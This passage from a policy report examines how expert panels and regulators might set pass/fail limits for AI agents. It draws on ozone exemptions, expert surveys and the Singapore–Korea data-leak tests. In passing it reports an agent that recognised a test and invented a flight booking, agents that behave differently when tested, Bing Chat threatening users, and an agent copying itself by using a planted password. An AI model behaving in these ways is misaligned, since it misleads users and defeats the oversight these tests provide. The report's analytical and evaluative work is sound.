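- the country is making an appropriate effort to develop and approve alternatives.

A country that wants an exemption names the crop, the amount and the reasons. A committee of specialists under the technology and economics panel checks the request against the criteria and recommends an amount, and the parties decide. The committee also applies standard assumptions, which the parties must approve, such as how much methyl bromide a hectare needs. If a country asks for 90 tonnes based on 300 kilograms per hectare, and the standard is 200, the committee could recommend 60 tonnes without questioning the need for an exemption.

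This committee's work resembles the official's decision about the email agent more closely than that of any other expert body discussed so far. It compares each application with criteria it did not set, and recommends yes, no or a smaller amount. It still needs judgement, because the parties did not say how large a loss makes an alternative economically infeasible. If switching would cost a strawberry grower 10% of the harvest, two experts could disagree on whether the criterion is met.

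The procedure did not stop the phase-out. In 2005 the United States had an exemption for about 37% of its 1991 level, which critics considered far too generous. By 2016 the exemption had fallen below 1%. Applicants had to submit new evidence regularly, so an exemption could lapse as alternatives improved.

### What AI has and lacks for each route

| | Radiation | Carcinogens in California | Ozone |
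|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures | UNSCEAR and the ICRP assess the risk; employers measure doses | IARC grades the evidence; businesses estimate exposure | The scientific panel estimates ODPs; countries report tonnes |
| Who chooses the limit | The ICRP recommends one, and national regulators decide | California | The parties to the treaty |
| Who adopts it | National governments, often following IAEA standards | California's voters, through a law that covers IARC's findings | The parties, with binding force |
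| How it is revised | New ICRP recommendations after 13 to 17 years, then new national rules | IARC reviews a substance again, and the state updates its list | Reviews at least every four years, then a decision by the parties |

The radiation route depends on a measurable dose and a known relation between dose and harm. For the email agent, the leak rate could serve as the dose. The harm per leak is unknown, but researchers could estimate it from incident reports if more companies filed them. A model may also behave differently in a test, whereas measuring radiation does not change the damage it does. The AI panels do UNSCEAR's part of the work, but AI has no body with the ICRP's standing to recommend limits. Such a body would need regulators to trust its judgement of what is tolerable, but it would not need a treaty, since the ICRP has none. Like the NRC, it could start from a comparison,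 in this case with how often human employees send confidential files to the wrong person.

A classification like IARC's needs only evidence that something can cause harm, and there is plenty of such evidence for AI. Deciding what to classify is harder. Glyphosate is the same molecule today as when IARC classified it in 2015, but developers replace AI models within months, faster than IARC could complete a review. A regulator could avoid this problem by classifying features instead of models, for instance any agent that can both read messages from strangers and send files. This category would include nearly every email agent, good or bad, so the classification could sensibly trigger a duty to run the 300 attacks but not a ban.

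The ozone route requires the most political agreement, because the parties had accepted binding limits before the panels had anything to judge. They could also measure the controlled chemicals in tonnes, and industry was developing substitutes. AI has no such treaty, although only a few companies develop the most capable models, which would make a limit easier to monitor. A national regulator could still use the exemption procedure without a treaty. It might ban administrator privileges for email agents unless the developer shows that no feasible alternative exists, and ask a panel to check each application. The regulator would have to define "feasible" more precisely than the ozone treaty did, for example by counting an alternative as feasible if it completes at least 90% of the same tasks.

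## Expert surveys and joint tests: how far specialists agree on limits and methods

An AI body modelled on the ICRP would need a limit its members agree on and a test method that gives different testers the same result for the same system. Surveys of specialists give some idea of how hard it would be to agree on a limit. Government institutes have begun to run the same tests separately and compare their scores.

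### Agreement on general practices

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of specialists at AI companies, universities and civil society organisations, carried out in spring 2023, before the first AI safety summit. Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied (55%). They were asked whether they agreed with 50 statements about what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks). On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each statement and under 5% disagreed.

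| What companies should do | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 98% |
| Restrict unsafe uses of a model | 98% |
| Pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" | 92% |
| Not open-source powerful models unless they can show that it is sufficiently safe | 84% |
| Register training runs above a certain size with a government | 78% |
| Not deploy models that are much more capable than any existing ones | 57% |
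| Tell other AI companies before deploying a powerful model | 42% |

Support tends to fall as the commitments become more specific. Schuett and colleagues suspect that fewer people would have agreed with their abstract statements if these had specified how to carry out each practice. But the statements also differ in other ways. For example, telling a competitor about an unreleased product is commercially awkward however the statement is worded.

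Most respondents who didn't agree were undecided rather than opposed. Of the 38 people who answered the question about telling other companies, 16 agreed, five disagreed and 17 were neutral or didn't know. A panel could perhaps persuade some of those 17 with better evidence.

Even the popular statements don't set thresholds, such as how many hacking tasks a model must solve before its capabilities count as "sufficiently dangerous". Respondents from AI companies agreed with the list more than academics did, possibly because companies already followed or planned some of the practices.

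More recent surveys also find broad agreement on what to do. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, published in October 2026, covers audits of whether AI systems keep working under unusual or hostile conditions. For the paper, 128 practitioners rated 43 requirements drawn from the research literature. About 81% of the ratings were in favour, 13% neutral and 6% against.

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers which technical work would do most to prevent severe harm. They invited 515 people, but only 53 replied. Respondents rated research areas from 1 to 5 for importance and for how much progress $10 million could buy over two years. Better evaluation methods scored 4.1 and 4.2, with unusually little disagreement. Respondents disagreed most about research on putting safety mechanisms in place.

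The ranking is weak evidence because the top-ranked area received only three importance ratings, and because respondents chose which areas to rate and may have favoured their own. Still, the result fits the Singapore Consensus, whose contributors also gave evaluation a high priority.

### Estimates of catastrophic risk

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds. After each round, they see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can change their own. This lets them learn from each other without deferring to the most famous expert.

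An expert survey can aim to find disagreement rather than consensus. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes a two-round Policy Delphi held in mid-2024 with 29 European experts on AI governance. The first round was meant to identify the issues on which they disagreed most.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger Delphi study, run in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. The researchers recruited partly through public self-nomination, so there is no overall response rate, but 20% of the 826 people whose invitations they could track took part.

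The experts considered 24 risks, each rating only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. If companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for AI with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, but fell to about 12% with pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

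These averages conceal wide disagreement. Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9–26.4% for the 21.5% figure. This describes the uncertainty of the average, not the range of opinions, but it allows a rough estimate of the spread. If n experts rated the risk and the interval extends about 4.75 points on either side of the average, the standard deviation of their answers is roughly

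4.75 × √n / 1.96

Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, so the standard deviation is somewhere between 14 and 31 percentage points. An expert who said 5% and one who said 40% could both be fairly typical of the panel. Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe, even after three rounds.

The experts agreed much more on who is responsible for dealing with the risks. On this question, the study defined consensus strictly, as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% exactly on it. By this standard, the experts agreed for most risks that developers of general-purpose AI bear a high or primary responsibility. The researchers did not apply the same test to the probabilities, because it does not suit answers spread over several levels of harm.

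The experts estimated how likely a catastrophe is, but not how high that likelihood can get before someone must act. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. But they used 10% only as a reference level for comparing risks, and did not ask the panel to endorse it as a limit.

Experts can sometimes agree on whether a risk exceeds a limit without agreeing on the size of the risk. If the limit were one in 1,000, the expert who said 5% and the one who said 40% would both conclude that the risk exceeded it. They would disagree only if the limit fell between their estimates. But the estimates concern whole categories of risk worldwide, so a regulator could not use them to fail a particular email agent.

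The panel may also have been unusually worried, because its members were specialists in AI risk and some had put themselves forward. Saeri and colleagues point to research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. Individual researchers differ even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

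There is no standard definition of a very bad outcome either. O'Brien and colleagues define "severe harm" as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact. California's law on catastrophic risk uses 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues originally planned to count losses above $10 billion as catastrophic, but raised the threshold to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. Comparing percentages from these sources would therefore mean comparing the probabilities of different events.

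These results suggest that agreement falls as questions move from general practices to numbers, but they do not prove it, because the surveys differed in their respondents, questions and years. To test this directly, researchers would ask one panel whether developers should assess a risk, whether there should be a limit on it, and then what the limit should be. Respondents to the surveys by Schuett, O'Brien and Saeri were not asked to choose a tolerable level of risk.

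### Proposed thresholds and red lines

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies' published thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to compare them or to check whether a model has crossed one. It proposes deriving common thresholds for cyberattacks and biological misuse from expected harm, which is the probability of each outcome multiplied by the damage it would do, added up over all outcomes.

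If a model creates a one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that does $10 billion of damage, the expected harm is $10 million a year. Two companies that use different hacking tests could both convert their scores into this unit if they had good enough models of how attacks happen. But a rare $10 billion disaster can have the same expected harm as a certain yearly loss of $10 million, and many people would find the disaster worse.

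Developers mostly avoid stating how much expected harm they would accept. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they usually define acceptable risk through capability thresholds, without saying how likely or severe the harm may be. When they do compare risks, they use different baselines.

Experts can also help develop thresholds without endorsing them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew on two workshops with people from universities, companies, civil society and governments. The participants included Stuart Russell and Chris Meserole of the Singapore Consensus's steering committee, but the paper notes that participants do not necessarily endorse its recommendations.

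Red lines have attracted more public support. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from China and the West. At their March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants agreed, among other things, that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, urging governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026.

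The Beijing red line sets a limit, because it allows no exceptions, but a tester would still have to decide what counts as crossing it. If an engineer approves a training run that an AI agent designed, does that count as explicit approval for the agent to improve itself? If testers leave a server password in a file and the agent uses it to copy itself, is the agent or the server's owner at fault?

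The word "able" also makes the rule hard to test. One successful copy proves that a system can copy itself, but 300 failed attempts show only that its success rate in such attempts is probably below 1%. The result also depends on the server, since a model might escape from a badly secured one but not from a well-secured one. A regulator could make the rule easier to test by requiring particular security measures, but the rule would then apply more to the servers than to the model.

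### Joint tests by government institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI. In November 2024 they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK AI Security Institute's page *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and focuses on how to evaluate AI.

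Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have run three joint exercises. In the first, they tested one model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and discussed how differences in method affected the results. The second examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

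The third exercise tested agents, and its results came out in July 2025. The EU's AI Office, which supervises frontier models in Europe, was one of three members that ran the exercise's cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). This gave the Office some practical experience of how hard such tests are to run.

Agents did much worse than chatbots had in the earlier exercise. UK AISI reports that the best pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for another, compared with about 99% in the earlier conversational tests. But the models, topics and amounts of data also differed, so the institutes treat the drop only as a sign that agents may be harder to make safe.

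### The Singapore–Korea test of data leaks

The joint test closest to the email agent comes from Singapore and South Korea. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) describe how the two countries' AI safety institutes gave the same 12 office and personal tasks to the same three models. They identify the models only as A and B, which are closed, and C, which has open weights.

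These tests checked whether agents leak information while doing ordinary work, with no attacker involved, unlike in the email agent example. In one task, the agent had to send a meeting summary to another company without including an internal note about possibly suing that company. Other tasks involved welcoming new employees, handling refunds and booking a flight.

Each institute designed six of the tasks, and both ran all 12. They built their testing software separately but agreed on its main features and on how to score the results. Each ran every task ten times with each model, for a total of 720 runs. A fourth model simulated the user and judged the results against five to 15 yes-or-no criteria per task.

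The criteria were as factual as possible. For example, the judge could check whether an email contained API keys, which are passwords for software, rather than whether it disclosed sensitive information. This leaves less room for interpretation, but the testers have to think of every important kind of secret in advance.

A run counted as fully successful only if the agent met every applicable criterion for doing the task correctly and handling the data safely.

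| Tasks designed by | Model | Fully successful in Singapore's runs | Fully successful in Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 10 of 60 (17%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |
| Singapore | B | 35 of 60 (58%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |
| Singapore | C | 14 of 60 (23%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| Korea | A | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Korea | B | 20 of 55 (36%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| Korea | C | 10 of 52 (19%) | 11 of 60 (18%) |

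In five of the six pairs, the two institutes' results are within five percentage points, which is closer than one might expect from about 60 runs each. The exception is Model B on Singapore's tasks. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap that large in about one comparison in 100, and in at least one of six comparisons about 6% of the time. Chance could explain the gap, but a difference in method seems more likely. Both institutes found that Model B handled data safely in nearly all these runs, so the gap came from how often it did the work correctly.

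Other scores differed more. On Korea's tasks, Model C met 90% of the correctness criteria in Singapore's runs but only 74% in Korea's. If the pass mark were 80%, it would pass in Singapore's runs and fail in Korea's. The ranking on the same tasks also changed, with Model B the most correct in Singapore's runs and Model A the most correct in Korea's.

### Why the results differed

Baek and colleagues conclude that scores are hard to reproduce when testers build their software independently. The institutes ran the model in different software, used different versions of some tools and had the agent consult the simulated user in different ways. Singapore stopped an agent after 60 steps, while Korea stopped it after 150 messages. The institutes kept such differences on purpose, to see the same problem under different conditions, but nobody can tell which difference changed the scores. To find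 out, the institutes could change one at a time, for instance by using Korea's tools in Singapore's software.

Some of the discrepancy comes from how testers count unfinished runs. Singapore left out 17 runs on Korea's tasks because the agent did not finish within the limit, while Korea had no such runs. If Singapore had counted them as failures, its success rates would have been 20%, 33% and 17%, all within two points of Korea's. A regulator would need a rule for unfinished runs, since a developer could otherwise improve its agent's score by having it stall on difficult tasks.

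Testers also need to decide how to score an agent that never reaches the risky step, such as one that fails to write the email in which it could have leaked information. Baek and colleagues marked the safety criteria for such steps as not applicable and left them out of the safety score. For Model C on Korea's tasks, this removed 19% of the safety criteria in Korea's runs but under 3% in Singapore's. The two safety scores therefore covered different amounts of risky behaviour.

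The simulated user was another source of variation. It sometimes made up facts, such as a confirmation number for a flight that the agent had failed to book. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, it began to act as the assistant instead of the user. Giving it more information about each task reduced the made-up facts, but two simulated customers may still send different messages to the same agent.

The judge was more reliable. When people checked a tenth of the runs, they agreed with it on 405 of 408 criteria in Singapore's sample and 390 of 408 in Korea's. But a run can fail on a single criterion, and even in Singapore's sample people disagreed with the judge on at least one criterion in roughly one run in 12.

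Most of these disagreements were about interpretation. In one run, the agent was supposed to summarise software problems and remove any secrets, but it read only the titles. The judge rated the run safe because the agent revealed no secrets. The human reviewer thought the agent had not seen the secrets, so the run could not show whether it would have protected them. A written rule could settle this case, but testers would probably keep finding new cases.

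### Agreement between testers and safety in use

Large differences between models showed up in both countries. In one of Singapore's tasks, a pushy customer asks for the names and prices of a shop's suppliers, which the agent must keep secret. In Singapore's runs, Models A and C always did the task correctly but never met all the safety criteria, and in Korea's runs they met them all at most 20% of the time. Model B met every applicable safety criterion in both countries. A regulator with a rule against disclosing supplier details could fail A and C without first resolving the smaller discrepancies.

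Model B's good result is harder to use. It met all the safety criteria in all 60 runs of Singapore's six tasks. By the rule of three, this puts its failure rate below about 5% at 95% confidence, but only for those tasks. Ten more runs of the refund task would provide little evidence of how the agent handles medical records. Model B also made at least one data-handling mistake in nearly half of the runs of Korea's tasks, so six tasks were clearly too few to establish that it is safe in general.

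Agreement between the institutes could also reflect a shared mistake. Both used the same model as the user and the judge, so both could miss a leak that this model tends to overlook. Requiring every tester to use the same software would make scores easier to reproduce, but any fault in that software would then affect every tester. A regulator could reduce this risk by having a second laboratory repeat some tests with its own software and investigating any large differences.

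A few agents also detected that they were in a test. When the booking website failed to open, one inferred that it was in a demonstration, made up a reservation and added the flights to the calendar. Even if both institutes reproduced this behaviour perfectly, they might still not know what the agent would do with a real customer.

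## Arguments over whether a scientific panel should set criteria

The Singapore and South Korean institutes did not have to approve or reject an agent, so they could compare their results without choosing a pass mark. A regulator has to choose one, and might prefer to leave the choice to a scientific panel. Philosophers, climate scientists and AI researchers have given several reasons why a panel should refuse, but there are good replies to most of these reasons.

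### Values and the cost of error

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot accept a hypothesis without making a value judgement.

1. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
2. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
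3. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question.
4. Accepting a hypothesis, such as "this agent is safe enough to release", therefore involves an ethical judgement.

Rudner compares a drug that may contain a lethal dose of a poison with a batch of belt buckles that may be defective. Concluding that the drug is safe requires much stronger evidence, because a mistake could kill people.

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, describes how earlier philosophers tried to limit values to how scientists come up with ideas and keep them out of how scientists justify those ideas. This separation fails if the justification depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Values can also enter before anyone draws a conclusion. In earlier work on dioxin, Douglas discussed pathologists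 who examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed cancer. Someone scoring a borderline run of the email agent as a leak or a pass is in a similar position.

A short calculation shows how values can change a verdict. Let p be the probability that the email agent is unsafe, given the test results. Let A be the harm from approving an unsafe agent and R the harm from rejecting a safe one. Approval has the lower expected harm if pA < (1 − p)R, which means

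p < R / (A + R)

Two panels could agree on every measurement and still reach opposite verdicts if they weighed the two possible errors differently. In the earlier example, an unsafe agent had a 50% chance of recognising the tests, and a clean run left a 5.5% probability that the agent was unsafe. If approving an unsafe agent is nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the cut-off is 10% and the official should approve the agent. If it is 19 times as bad, the cut-off is 5% and the official should reject it.

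The conclusion that experts must never choose a limit needs a further premise, such as that only people who answer to the public should make value judgements on its behalf. In radiation protection, the ICRP judges which risks are tolerable, but governments can reject its advice.

A panel can also avoid choosing by stating limits conditionally. If X is the highest leak rate that a government will tolerate, and α is the chance it will accept of passing an agent that leaks at exactly that rate, the number of clean trials needed is about

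n ≈ ln(1/α) / X

The panel could publish the results and let the government choose a row and a column.

| Highest tolerable leak rate | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence | Clean trials needed at 99% confidence | Leaks per million attacks at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 460 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,600 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 46,000 | 100 |

Rudner anticipated this reply. He says that a scientist who reports that a probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, which again requires deciding that the evidence is strong enough. The table, for instance, assumes that the trials are independent and that the agent does not recognise them as trials. The panel could list these assumptions as further conditions, but an official without a laboratory cannot check them, so the panel eventually has to vouch for some of them itself.

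Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Part of her case concerns the form in which these advisers have to communicate results. For example, IPCC scientists who put a probability between 60% and 70% have to decide whether to call the outcome "likely", and they may reasonably consider whether a false alarm or false reassurance would do more damage.

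Under the conditional reply, the panel therefore no longer makes the largest value judgement, the choice of the limit, but it still makes some smaller ones. Rudner proposed that scientists be precise about the value judgements they make. A panel could do this by explaining, for example, why it counted borderline runs as leaks.

### Credibility and usefulness

Another objection concerns what happens to a panel after it recommends a limit.

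1. Governments and companies with opposed interests accept a panel's findings because they consider it neutral.
2. Any limit suits some of them better than others.
3. Those who dislike the limit will begin to doubt the findings as well.
4. A panel that wants people to believe its findings should therefore not recommend limits.

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished several roles for experts. A science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers, such as how many clean trials would support a limit of 0.1%. An issue advocate argues for a particular choice. An honest broker sets out the options and their consequences and leaves the choice to others. A panel would be an honest broker if it published the whole table above, and an issue advocate if it recommended the middle row.

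David Cash and colleagues (2003) proposed a widely used test of whether scientific advice will influence decisions. People must find the advice credible (scientifically sound), salient (relevant to the decision they face) and legitimate (produced by a process that treated different interests and values fairly). Improving one of these can harm another. Excluding company staff, for example, might make a panel more legitimate but less expert.

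The reply to the neutrality argument is that policymakers don't use advice that doesn't help them make a decision. The Council on Foreign Relations says that too much government involvement can compromise a panel's scientific credibility, but complete isolation can make its findings irrelevant to policymakers. The IPCC's 25–40% range mattered to the Dutch courts because it translated a climate goal into emissions cuts that a country could make.

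Experience in other fields only partly supports the claim that a panel loses credibility by recommending limits. The ICRP recommends them, and most countries follow its advice. IARC's classification of glyphosate led to years of litigation even though IARC doesn't recommend limits. However, the ICRP built its reputation over decades, while the UN's AI panel is new and could easily become known mainly for a disputed limit. A new panel would be safer starting with a table of options, provided that a decision-maker has asked for one.

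### Consensus and dissent

A group that has to agree on a text tends to keep only the claims that all its members accept. The risk of rare disasters is hard to estimate, so members disagree about it and the text may understate it. A limit based on the text could then be too lenient.

The IPCC's 2007 report projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets because scientists did not understand it well enough to include it. The report disclosed this, but a reader who saw only the range could mistake 59 centimetres for the worst case. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues criticised the IPCC's emphasis on consensus in 2007, and later examined expert assessments of ice sheets, acid rain and ozone in the book *Discerning Experts* (2019).

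Bommasani, who supports building consensus on AI, accepts the criticism. He notes that the IPCC often prioritizes expected outcomes with numerical estimates because experts can agree on them, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

Suppose ten experts estimate the probability that a model will contribute to a disaster. Eight say 1% and two say 20%. The median is 1% and the average is 4.8%, so if the limit is 2%, the model passes by the median and fails by the average. All ten could sign a statement that the probability is "at least 1%", but readers would not learn that two of them put it at 20%.

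A panel can avoid hiding such disagreement by reporting ranges and minority views. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, written after a workshop with 22 experts, that disagreement can be informative. They recommend using several risk models with different assumptions to estimate how likely and how severe a harm is. If the results differ, researchers can find out which assumption is responsible. Two models may also agree on which of three safeguards works best, even if one predicts ten times as much damage as the other.

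An official given a range of expert estimates still needs a rule for deciding whether a model fails when the average estimate exceeds the limit or when even one expert's estimate does. If the law does not set this rule, a developer will quote the lowest estimate and its opponents will quote the highest.

### Speed

AI systems change so fast that a criterion based on even a yearly report could be out of date when it takes effect.

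Some parts of a criterion go out of date faster than others. Test attacks become outdated quickly, because developers train their agents to resist known attacks and attackers invent new ones. The limit on the leak rate lasts longer, because a leaked medical record does the same harm whichever model leaks it. The limit may still need revision as use grows, since ten times as many attacks at the same leak rate cause ten times as many leaks.

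A panel could therefore recommend a procedure instead of a score on a fixed test. For the email agent, the rule might require an outside laboratory to assemble 300 new attacks in the three months before release, using the best published methods. The limit could stay at 1%. Without a limit, an agent could leak in half the attacks and still comply. But a developer whose agent is tested in December may face harder attacks than one whose agent was tested in March.

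Panels can also publish short updates, as the International AI Safety Report already does. Most participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that risk models should be updated when new evidence appears, not only on a fixed schedule. Possible triggers include the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, and evidence that contradicts one of the model's assumptions. Maintainers would need to record each assumption in the risk model and the evidence for it. If one assumption was that agents cannot recognise tests, a single experiment contradicting this could show which estimates to revise. Such updates would be quicker than a full report, but fewer outsiders would have time to check them.

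### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Officials also have to decide what to do while evidence is missing. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, and said the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments pursue "highly committal" policies. Its reasoning is roughly that costly rules need strong evidence of the risk, that the evidence for many AI risks is still weak, and that governments should therefore collect more before adopting such rules.

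Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence can prevent governments from getting the evidence at all. Companies hold much of it and have little reason to publish it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. A rule requiring incident reports would have produced evidence, but opponents could have rejected the rule as "not evidence-based".

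Casper and colleagues also argue that existing evidence is skewed toward risks that are easy to measure and have happened before. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine successful launches before it exploded on its tenth in 1986. Nine successes alone only show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 28%. The other shuttles' flights provided more evidence, but a record without accidents can reassure people even when it is too short to be strong evidence of safety.

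Critics compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tactics that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to delay regulation. They also object that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. The article later acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it does not show that the article's argument is wrong.

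The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Both want incident reporting, testing and monitoring. Bommasani and his co-authors set four milestones: a taxonomy of risks, research on the marginal risk of AI, a taxonomy of possible policies, and a plan that matches policies to circumstances. Casper and colleagues find these milestones easy to agree with but too vague for anyone to tell when they have been met.

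The main disagreement is over what governments should do when evidence is lacking. Bommasani and his co-authors think governments should then hold back from highly committal policies, and they give regulators no particular role in producing the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues see the lack of evidence as a reason to regulate. They want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, and propose 15 objectives for such rules.

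A duty to run the 300 attacks on the email agent and publish the results would produce evidence without banning anything. It would require a property and a test procedure, but no limit. A rule barring any agent with a leak rate above 1% from the market would be a much bigger commitment. Both sides could probably support the duty to test, although Bommasani's side might ask whether its cost would drive out small developers. They would be more likely to disagree about the ban.

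A ban also requires deciding who must prove what. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) contrasts two answers. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, so he recommends tests convincing enough to justify intervention, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk industries do, but concede that developers cannot yet fully explain how their systems reach conclusions.

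The burden of proof can decide the result of a test. Suppose the limit is 1%, the required confidence is 95%, and the testers run 300 attacks. If the developer has to show that the leak rate is below 1%, the agent fails if it leaks even once. If the regulator has to show that the rate is above 1%, the agent fails only if it leaks at least seven times. With one to six leaks, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. A panel can calculate these numbers, but legislators should decide who has the burden.

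### Proposals for new bodies

Several proposals would give experts a larger role in developing criteria. One practical way to compare them is to ask whether somebody has requested the criteria and whether somebody has the power to adopt them. The example of the IPCC's inventory task force suggests that a method is much more likely to become law when both are true.

Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the best-known AI research conference, should lead the search for consensus. It had over 16,000 people attending in person in 2024. He would leave the International AI Safety Report to summarise evidence, and thinks the intergovernmental AI summits are too political for this work. He suggests low-cost pilots:

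- a standing working group that meets throughout the year and presents its conclusions at the conference
- a special track for papers that survey researchers' views or explain why studies conflict
- debates on disputed questions, with surveys before and after the conference.

The pilots could produce an agreed list of valid tests, or principles for thresholds that combine training compute with test results. The European Commission would be an obvious user of such a list, because the AI Act requires "state of the art" evaluations, but Bommasani does not propose that it request one. Industry influence is another difficulty, since Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023, according to Casper and colleagues. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage that influence in much the same way as it handles conflicts of interest in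 reviewing papers.

Jackson and colleagues consider a body that would compare independently developed risk models, as the IPCC does for the climate. Workshop participants liked the idea but doubted that the IPCC was a good model for governance. The IPCC's need for consensus exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and AI companies would have similar incentives. Broad participation might make an AI body more legitimate, but it could also make agreement harder.

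Such a body would also have to allow for what its risk models leave out. Suppose the limit is $15 million of expected damage a year, and a risk model covers only some of the ways an AI system could help hackers. If the model estimates $20 million, the system fails, because the missing scenarios can only add to the total. If it estimates $10 million, an official still cannot pass the system, because the missing scenarios might add more than $5 million. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current methods produce lower bounds, while setting thresholds requires upper bounds. They list the design of the new body as a research question and do not specify who would commission its work or apply the results.

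According to Scholefield and colleagues, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) recommends several complementary reports with different contributors, because countries differ in their priorities and expertise. To attract as many countries as possible, a UN panel would cover benefits as well as risks, while the International AI Safety Report would continue to concentrate on the risks of advanced AI. Governments have largely followed this plan, which gives them better findings but was not designed to produce criteria that an AI system can pass or fail.

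Other proposals would create something closer to a methods body, and Scholefield and colleagues describe two. Kristina Fort suggests that government AI safety institutes write standards themselves, which would be faster than waiting for the International Organization for Standardization but might seem less legitimate. Robert Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organisation that would set standards and certify countries that enforce them. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, which would give governments a strong reason to adopt the standards.

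Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes could pause the development of models above a compute threshold. This would first require agreement on the threshold. In the proposals for international agreements that Scholefield and colleagues review, thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes the most ambitious role for the UN. The conference is a China-based international organisation, and researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work. The paper proposes a UN platform that would set standards, oversee their use and gradually create obligations for countries through conventions. It also proposes shared testing tools and risk categories modelled on the international scale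 for nuclear accidents. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) suggests a more modest option, in which governments would collect risk data within a UN framework. This would make national data easier to compare but would not set a limit.

| Proposal | What it would produce | Who asks for it | Who adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS-led consensus | Agreed tests and principles for thresholds | The conference itself | Not named |
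| Body that compares risk models | Ranges of estimated harm | Not named | Not named |
| Several complementary assessments | Findings | Governments | No criterion to adopt |
| Standards written by AI safety institutes | Test methods and management standards | The institutes themselves | Not named |
| International AI Organisation | Standards and certificates for countries | Not named | Countries that want certification |
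| Treaty with a compute threshold | Audits and decisions to pause development | Countries that join | The same countries, through their institutes |
| UN platform | Standards and shared testing tools | The General Assembly, through a mandate | Countries, through conventions |

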